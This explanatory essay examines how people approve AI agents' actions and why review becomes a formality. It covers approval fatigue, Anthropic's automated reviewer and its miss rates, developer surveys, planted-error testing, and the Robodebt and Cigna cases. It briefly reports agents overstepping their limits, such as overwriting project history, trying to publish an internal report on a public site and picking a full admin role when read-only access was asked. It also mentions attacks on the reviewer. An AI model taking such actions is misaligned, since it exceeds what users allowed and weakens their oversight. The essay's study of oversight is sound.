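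Anthropic made more modest claims for the reviewer in an earlier post. The reviewer missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user may have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The August figures compare the reviewer with typical users, most of whom are evidently less careful.

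The August article defends a change that Anthropic was making to its own product, and the company chose the measures. But the article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. By that standard, the wholesaler's manager should keep approving the larger payments.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

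Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. If they were simply giving up on oversight, we would expect them to interrupt less often as automatic approval rises.

This is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would have happened anyway. A user who approves each action individually can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who approves actions automatically has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are not typical. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical about the same data and wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

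The reasons for the interruptions also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. These interruptions are useful supervision, but they don't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous command.

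Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these pauses it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it seeks approval for an action. Such pauses help a person who isn't watching closely if the agent recognises its own uncertainty. The wholesaler's agent wouldn't have paused over the missing olive oil, because it never considered the delivery. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

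The February study also covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other firms had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for simple work (87%). Claude made all these classifications. Anthropic checked them and found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

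Nearly half of those calls came from software engineering, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version, so a programmer can reasonably let the agent run and check afterwards. At the wholesaler, one tool call in four is a payment, and spotting a problem is much less useful once the money has gone. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

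### What users of other agents report

Surveys also cover other companies' agents, although they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Most of the developers used several agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and 64% of the 203 said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

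Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for approving actions this way, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

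Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom compensate with closer review or additional safeguards, but found none. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more requests without looking at them, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. This is evidence against the optimistic interpretation of Anthropic's February figures, at least for the prompts that these developers still saw.

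Developers who knew about the risks didn't seem to approve actions more carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

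In a second survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 practitioners described how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, people save some attention for risky requests, although Anthropic's testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands.

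Approval prompts are often uninformative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the prompts in ChatGPT Actions and in the default setting of the agent Manus contain little more than "Allow this action?". Most prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or losing files, and attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some reports involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in that file.

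### Why people stop reading

A person who approves a bad command may have trusted the agent too much, grown used to the prompts, or lost track of the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that AI agents encourage all three.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made errors in about 55% of the scenarios where they could have checked the information in front of them. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position, since the dangerous command was on the screen.

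*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. Each harmless prompt gives the user a little more reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. Reading prompts less carefully as a result can be rational. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a proper reading takes thirty seconds, a user has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to catch one. The reading is worthwhile if the command would wipe a customer database, but not if it would delete a scratch file that takes a minute to replace.

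Doctors have long faced a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns them about drug interactions and doses. They override many of the warnings. Dismissing a warning is much like approving an agent's command, since either click lets work continue. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of alert fatigue among primary-care clinicians. The clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got several in one visit or the same ones repeatedly, but their response to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. If approval prompts work the same way, removing repeated and uninformative ones should help more than giving people a rest.

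*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on well enough to judge what should happen next. A programmer who has just run ten commands knows why the eleventh deletes a folder. If an agent ran those ten while she was at lunch and now asks to delete the folder, she has to reconstruct the reason or guess. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents routinely puts people in this position, because the agent produces information faster than anyone can follow.

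People often don't notice that they have lost track of what an agent is doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews by the same team, a user recalled that only an AI's citation of a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it".

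*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) similarly found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This shortcut saves a lot of time and usually works, but it misses the silent defects that need a person's judgement.

### Does supervising an agent erode the skill it needs?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a task makes the human operator's remaining job harder. The machine does the routine work, so the operator gets less practice but must still take over when something unusual happens. As the machine improves, these occasions become rarer and the operator is less prepared for them.

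Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who supervises an agent stops doing the work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. The supervisor becomes less able to catch errors, approves more and practises less, which Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that write confident summaries over agents that do good work.

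Little of the evidence for a loss of skill concerns agents. Most research on vigilance and skill concerns older kinds of automation, and much of the recent work studies people using chatbots, such as an experiment that measured reduced brain connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model. The evidence on agents is mainly Dhanorkar's study of developers, along with developers' own accounts. Dhanorkar documents the shortcuts developers take, but showing that skill has declined requires testing the same people before and after a long period of supervising agents. The proposed effect on training is a hypothesis.

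Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving. Both points are reasonable, but we can't tell from them how much skill people lose.

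Their slogan also conflates two causes. People lose a skill when they stop using it, but supervising an agent properly still uses some of it. A manager who compares twenty payments a week with the delivery records keeps practising that judgement, even if she forgets how to enter a payment at the bank. The clerk in Bristol gets no such practice, because he watches a log he can't read. The risk of losing skill is therefore probably greatest where approval has already become a habit. A firm can reduce that risk by having staff do some of the work themselves, as Leeds does one day a month.

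### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, which roughly fits the argument about challenge paths. Rejecting a plan can redirect everything that follows, whereas refusing one command may only lead the agent to try another way of doing the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach.

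The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also seem to care most about whether the agent is going in the right direction. When asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

But plans and commands differ in other ways. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, while a command can be hard to read even for a programmer. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, because the agent has to guess what the user wants. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful than those who don't.

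The number of prompts matters too. If a job has one plan and 16 commands, and users refuse each command with a probability of 3%, the chance that they refuse at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%,

the same as for the plan. Refusals probably cluster in some jobs, so the real figure would be lower, but users may object to a job nearly as often at the command stage as at the planning stage, with their objections spread over many more prompts.

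The two percentages therefore only weakly support the argument about challenge paths. A better test would show everyone the same prompts but let only half the people tell the agent what to do instead when they refuse. At the wholesaler, for example, half the clerks would only be able to approve or refuse the £4,180 payment for the olive oil, while the others could also tell the agent to check every invoice against the delivery record. If the second group caught more wrong payments without refusing more correct ones, the ability to redirect the agent would be the likely reason.

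## Which arrangements make human review more than a formality?

To compare the two groups of clerks, the wholesaler would have to count the correct payments each group refused as well as the wrong ones. A clerk who refused everything would stop every wrong payment, but no supplier would get its money. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful, rather than a procedural formality, if the person's involvement improves the system's decisions. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. This definition takes account of both kinds of error, and a firm can measure whether a reviewer meets it.

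### Discernment and willingness to refuse

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, how well she can detect errors, from her *response bias*, how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives. She needs to be both good at detecting errors and willing to refuse when she finds one.

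The theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger. Dangerous actions make a stronger impression on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some dangerous ones. She refuses any action whose impression exceeds her threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and a firm can calculate it from her refusals:

d′ = z(share of dangerous actions refused) − z(share of harmless actions refused)

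The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(3%) ≈ −1.9.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of harmless ones, which is roughly how often Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts, their d′ was about 0.8. The table's top row uses those figures, and the other rows describe invented reviewers. Each reviewer sees 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous.

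| Reviewer | d′ | Dangerous actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor discernment, seldom refuses | 0.8 | 1.4 | 30 |
| Poor discernment, refuses readily | 0.8 | 6.5 | 344 |
| Good discernment, hardly ever refuses | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Good discernment, refuses when fairly sure | 2.5 | 7.3 | 30 |

Two of these reviewers each stop 1.4 dangerous actions, but for different reasons. The first can't tell which actions are dangerous and needs better information. The second usually can tell but lets them through anyway, perhaps because refusing gets him into trouble, so he needs authority or protection. If a firm only told the first reviewer to be stricter, he would catch more dangerous actions but also hold up a third of the firm's legitimate work.

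### Sending fewer actions to a person

A firm can also change what the reviewer sees. Suppose again that 1,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. A reviewer who reads them all and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones stops about one. If a filter instead picks out 50 actions, eight of them dangerous, and she catches 60% of those eight, she stops about five and lets three through. The other two also go through, because the filter never shows them to her.

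This also saves time. Reviewing 1,000 actions at thirty seconds each takes more than eight hours. She could spend five minutes on each of the 50 and finish in just over four.

The 60% is an assumption, close to what Yan's participants achieved with a much higher share of bad actions. The share of dangerous actions that the firm stops is the share the filter sends to the reviewer multiplied by the share of those she catches. If the filter sends her 80%, she has to catch more than 17% of them to do better than someone who reads every action and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If her catch rate stayed at 13.6%, the firm would stop slightly fewer dangerous actions than it would without the filter.

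The filter's misses are hard to find. The 950 actions it didn't send for review include two dangerous ones, and a random sample of 50 would contain at least one of them only about a tenth of the time. Filters also miss some kinds of error consistently. A filter that sends only payments above £1,000 for review will never send a fraudulent invoice for £900, even if one arrives every week.

### When people have corrected machines

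Research that predates current AI agents shows that people can catch a machine's mistakes in the right conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff who did not want to investigate one of the highest-risk cases needed a supervisor's approval.

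A technical fault then fed the tool some wrong inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

The staff used the scores without following them blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated turned out to need services, compared with 15% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases the tool wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

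De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which gave them information independent of the faulty calculation. They had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. They could also overrule it, though doing so in the highest-risk cases required a supervisor's approval. The study looks back at events nobody controlled, so it can't establish which of these conditions mattered most. The "right" score was only the model's estimate, but later decisions about services suggest the staff had noticed something real.

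Someone approving an agent's actions often has none of this, because everything on her screen comes from the agent. At the wholesaler, the nearest equivalent to hearing the call is a delivery record that the warehouse enters and the agent cannot change.

People use their own judgement less when the machine's answer is already in front of them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, and some of these were also told when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think. They either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited thirty seconds for it, or saw it only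 if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, participants working without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately did so 8% of the time. Those who had to decide first, wait, or click before seeing it averaged 27%, so these three designs helped, but people still did worse than with no suggestion at all. Deciding first wasn't significantly better than waiting or clicking.

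Overall, the designs made no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56%. On questions where the AI was right, the averages imply that the designs lowered the share of correct answers from roughly 72% to 67%. Participants became somewhat more discerning but also somewhat more resistant to good advice. That trade-off would be worthwhile for a payment the firm can't get back, but probably not for a draft e-mail. Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more, so a firm that chooses a review screen based on staff preference may choose badly.

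### Does adding a person improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, shows both patterns. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but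 together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

The pattern is the same with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

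Sterz, Baum and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that organisations often adopt AI to do better than their experts and then ask the same experts to oversee it. If the agent is better than its reviewer at the whole task, letting her overrule any decision she likes will tend to lower the average quality of decisions.

But average accuracy can be a poor measure of oversight, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 990 of 1,000 payments right, and a reviewer stops one fraudulent payment of £4,180 but wrongly holds ten good ones, each costing £20 in staff time. The share handled correctly falls from 99% to 98.1%, yet the firm is £3,980 better off. A person can also be worse than the agent at the whole task but better at one part of it. For example, the wholesaler's agent matches invoices faster than anyone,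 but the warehouse staff know whether the oil arrived.

### Giving the person a decision worth making

The person should therefore handle the part of the work where she knows something the agent doesn't. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

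*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes choosing in advance which decisions must stay with a human, because people who look for errors afterwards grow complacent when a system is usually right. For the wholesaler, these decisions might be accepting a new supplier, changing bank details and making the first payment to a changed account. They come up a few times a week, and the manager can settle each with a phone call or a document from outside the agent's records.

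The review screen can also require more than a click. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, a clerk could enter the number of cases on the delivery note before the proposed payment appears. If he types 38 and the agent proposes to pay for 40, ordinary software can hold the payment even if he doesn't notice the mismatch. The firm also gets a record of what he knew when he decided.

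They also suggest *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. A list of sixty payments lets the manager see that three suppliers now share one bank account, which she would not have seen in separate prompts. But she can also approve all sixty with one click, so the screen should put the unusual payments at the top and let her refuse one without holding up the rest.

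Even a well-chosen set of decisions can grow too large for one person to review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists among the dangers of interacting agents that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. If the wholesaler tripled its agents' work, the filter would send the manager 150 actions instead of 50, and she would have a minute and forty seconds for each instead of five minutes. The firm should decide in advance what happens when she can't keep up. If payments wait until she has read them, suppliers will complain and the firm will notice that it needs another reviewer, but it may not notice if unread payments go out after an hour.

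### Planted errors

A firm can test its reviewers by slipping known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call *canaries*, into their work. Airport security services similarly add images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer misses too many canaries, the firm can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

The wholesaler could create a test payment by copying the olive-oil invoice with a different supplier and quantity, marking the payment so that the bank connection will never send it, and putting it in the queue. It should plant some errors before the filter, to test whether the filter sends them to the reviewer, and others after it, to test whether the reviewer catches them. It should also plant payments that look odd but are correct, such as one to a new account that someone has already confirmed by phone, so that a reviewer can't do well just by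 refusing more payments.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 90 planted errors. To reach that number, a small firm would have to collect results over several months or pool those of several reviewers, which measures the arrangement better than it measures any one person.

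Planted errors can also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer may later use the results to judge performance. Staff may then learn to recognise the planted errors and look only for those. Firms can make this harder by using real mistakes and changing the details, and by telling staff that they plant errors and won't use the results for pay or discipline.

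*How to Test for Compliance* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments in each workplace, which take a lot of resources. Testing with planted invoices offers an option between the two. A checklist can confirm that the wholesaler has a trained reviewer with a refuse button, while a few dozen planted invoices show whether she catches anything.

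### Recording what happened after a refusal

An override log should record what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, what she decided and why, and the outcome. Firms are most likely to leave out the outcome, but without it they can't tell a good refusal from a bad one.

In the example with 50 actions, suppose the reviewer also refuses 10% of the 42 harmless ones. She then makes about nine refusals, five of them right. Stopping five dangerous payments is well worth four unnecessary delays at £20 each, but a manager who saw only that nearly half her refusals were wrong might tell her to be less strict.

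Outcomes are easier to learn for some decisions than for others. Suppliers seldom complain about overpayments, so the log will record some bad approvals as successes. Similarly, at the Allegheny County hotline, social workers visited only the families whose cases staff chose to investigate, so there was no visit that could show whether the other families needed help. A second person should therefore check a sample of approvals as well as refusals.

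The log can also show signs that reviewers are no longer really reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether disagreement declines over a shift, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these warning signs could have an innocent explanation, such as growing skill or a better agent, and planted errors can help distinguish such explanations from inattention.

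*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses results over days or weeks to redesign the system or the work around it. A log is useful mainly for systemic oversight. If the manager corrects short deliveries every week, the firm should change the harness so that it compares invoices with delivery records, instead of relying on her to catch them.

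### Time, protection and rotation

A reviewer who recognises a dangerous payment will still approve it if refusing costs her too much. Suppose holding a correct payment costs the firm £20 and sending a wrong one costs it £4,180. If p is the chance that a payment is wrong, the firm gains from holding it whenever

p × £4,180 > (1 − p) × £20,

which means whenever p is above about 0.5%. A clerk whose manager reprimands him equally for a late payment and for a missed fraud has a different calculation, and he should hold a payment only if he thinks it more likely wrong than right. If nobody ever blames him for approving, he should never hold one. The clerk in Bristol, who needs a director's consent, is close to that position, and training him to spot fraud would change very little.

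So the firm has to align the clerk's incentives more closely with its own. It can treat a mistaken but reasonable refusal as part of the job, take responsibility for the delay, and drop targets for the number of payments he clears. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend *role separation*, so that the reviewer does not benefit from the approval. For example, a buyer whose bonus depends on keeping suppliers happy shouldn't decide whether to hold their payments.

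The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and not to use human oversight as a fallback for responsibility when the system fails. The requests are connected because a firm that gives a clerk ten seconds to review each payment and then disciplines him for missing a fraud is employing him to take the blame. Few people in that job would keep for long the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues include among the conditions for effective oversight, alongside power over the system and knowledge of the situation.

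People sometimes override a system even when they need permission to do so. Staff in Allegheny County left about a third of the flagged cases uninvestigated, although each decision not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. It probably helped that they could show the supervisor a reason.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. If fatigue was the cause, rotating reviewers through shorter turns should help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it, which also maintains their skill. But someone who takes over halfway through a long run doesn't know why the agent acted as it did, so the wholesaler would do better to change reviewers after the four o'clock batch has gone than during it.

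### When the reviewer is a machine

The selective-review calculation needed a filter, and an automated reviewer is one kind. It can also replace the person for most actions, which is how auto mode in Claude Code works. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The harness applies the user's own permission rules. It sets aside any rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
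2. A second model, the reviewer, checks the agent's tool calls against what the user wanted. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.
3. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

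Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, mainly sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when a user requests the action.

The reviewer also gets facts that a hurried person might not look up. It checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code, and whether there are unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard work. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude picked a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked both. People miss mistakes like the second because the command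 would have worked and the user would have got the access she asked for.

The return to manual approval is what Gaube and colleagues call a *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. She needs to know what is going on, but she has just had a stretch with no need to watch, and the prompts she now gets are the kind people tend to click through. She does at least learn that the agent has just failed repeatedly, which most approval prompts don't show. It would help her more if the harness first showed her the blocked actions together, so that she could see what the agent was trying to do.

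For some work, three blocks may also be too many to wait for. A blocked payment at the wholesaler does no harm, but three attempts to pay an unknown account are reason to pause the run immediately.

Anthropic's August article doesn't report how often the reviewer wrongly blocks harmless actions, so nobody can calculate its d′ from the 89% catch rate. Gusto, which uses auto mode, reports a block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer works without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. In a session of 200 harmless tool calls, wrongly blocking 1% would cause two interruptions, while wrongly blocking 10% would cause about twenty, enough to send the user back to manual approval.

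### Has the person delegated the review or abdicated it?

There are serious grounds for calling it abdication when a user leaves review to a classifier. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer must be a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By this standard, a classifier cannot be the overseer, however accurate it is, and if the user switches it on and stops looking, nobody is overseeing the agent. The same company may also supply the agent and the classifier, and the two models may miss the same problems. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used one model to audit another in their 2026 analysis, caution that even models from different families may make similar errors.

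But people delegate checking all the time. A finance director who relies on an internal auditor hasn't abdicated, as long as she knows how good the auditor is and can replace him. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity but allow technology to support it and organisations to distribute it among several people. The reviewer also replaces the typical user, who approves nearly everything. Keeping that user in charge of approvals on principle would preserve the appearance of control but let more dangerous commands through.

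I think the second view is right about single actions, but only under conditions that many users of auto mode probably don't meet. Delegation, as defined so far, requires the knowledge, power and occasion to correct the delegate. For an automated reviewer, somebody at the firm must know roughly how often it misses dangerous actions and blocks harmless ones in the firm's own work. That person must be able to tighten the reviewer's rules or withdraw its authority, and the agent must not be able to change either. The most damaging actions must also wait long enough for a person to step in, so the wholesaler would keep its four o'clock hold and its limits in the harness.

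Somebody must then review the reviewer, and somebody else must review that person, but each level has much less to do than the one below it. The wholesaler's agent makes 1,200 tool calls a week. Checking the automated reviewer might take 90 planted actions a quarter and an hour reading the log, which a manager can do while she is alert.

She would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the reviewer, because the firm's earlier measurements would be of a reviewer it no longer uses. A supplier can make such a change overnight. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer against Apollo Research's attacks, the reviewer caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. OpenAI released a new version of its automated reviewer shortly before Anthropic published a comparison with the old one.

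## What happens when the people affected cannot challenge an automated decision?

The reviewers discussed so far work for the organisation that uses the agent. The people harmed by a wrong decision are usually outside that organisation, but they often notice the error first, which is why fire-alarm oversight relies on their complaints. Governments and insurers automated decisions about people long before AI agents existed, so there is a record of what happened when the people affected complained.

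The systems in these cases were much simpler than AI agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights, and the US insurer Cigna compared claims with a list. nH Predict uses data on past patients to estimate how long a new patient will need care. None of them planned a task or chose its own tools, so they are a poor guide to how agents fail. But how an organisation handles complaints probably depends much less on the kind of software it uses.

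### Robodebt

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed total income only for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spread her A$13,000 across the whole year as A$500 a fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights in which she earned nothing. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight (these figures are invented), the calculation cut each of her thirteen payments by A$200 and produced a debt of A$2,600, although she owed nothing. Averaging is reliable only when earnings are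 steady, which is seldom the case for people who claim benefits for part of a year.

Previously, trained staff would have investigated the mismatch. The Senate committee report *Data matching* (Parliament of Australia) observed that the new system "in essence, outsources the clarification stage" to recipients, who got a letter directing them to a website. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that people had to disprove debts with old payslips and bank statements. Someone who no longer had these records could be left with the averaged figure, so the department could demand money without first establishing that it was owed.

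Recipients could ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to an independent body, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some won, and tribunal decisions against averaging went back to 2016, according to a minister's answer in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging, according to the public inquiry into the scheme, as quoted in The Canberra Times. The department also didn't appeal. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. A person who won could therefore escape her own debt while others in the same position never heard of the ruling.

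Internal review was no better at making tribunal findings known. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal review admitted she had never read a 2017 tribunal finding that robodebt debts could not be legally enforced.

A court ruling would have been harder to ignore. The University of Sydney (2023) accuses the government of having "gamed" the process. By its account, the first test case began in February 2019, and the government wiped the debt in May, just before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide. The government also wiped the debt in the second case, but that case continued because the government would not pay interest on money it had already collected. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging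 in November 2019, almost three years after the scheme first drew heavy public criticism. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme later that month.

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 500,000 people. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted the inquiry's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also criticised the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs for failing to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance", according to extracts published by Self-Employed Australia.

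Robodebt only partly fits the argument about challenge paths. According to that argument, overseers stop checking once their checks can't change anything, but the department had removed most of the checking at the start to save money. Weak challenges do help explain why the error lasted, because the department could concede or ignore one case at a time, and no single complaint forced it to reconsider the calculation.

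### Refusals that few people appeal

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a Cigna system that checks claims against a list of the tests and procedures the insurer accepts for particular illnesses and marks those that don't match for refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches, according to internal documents and former employees. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had formal but not real authority over these refusals, in the sense used earlier, because the list determined them.

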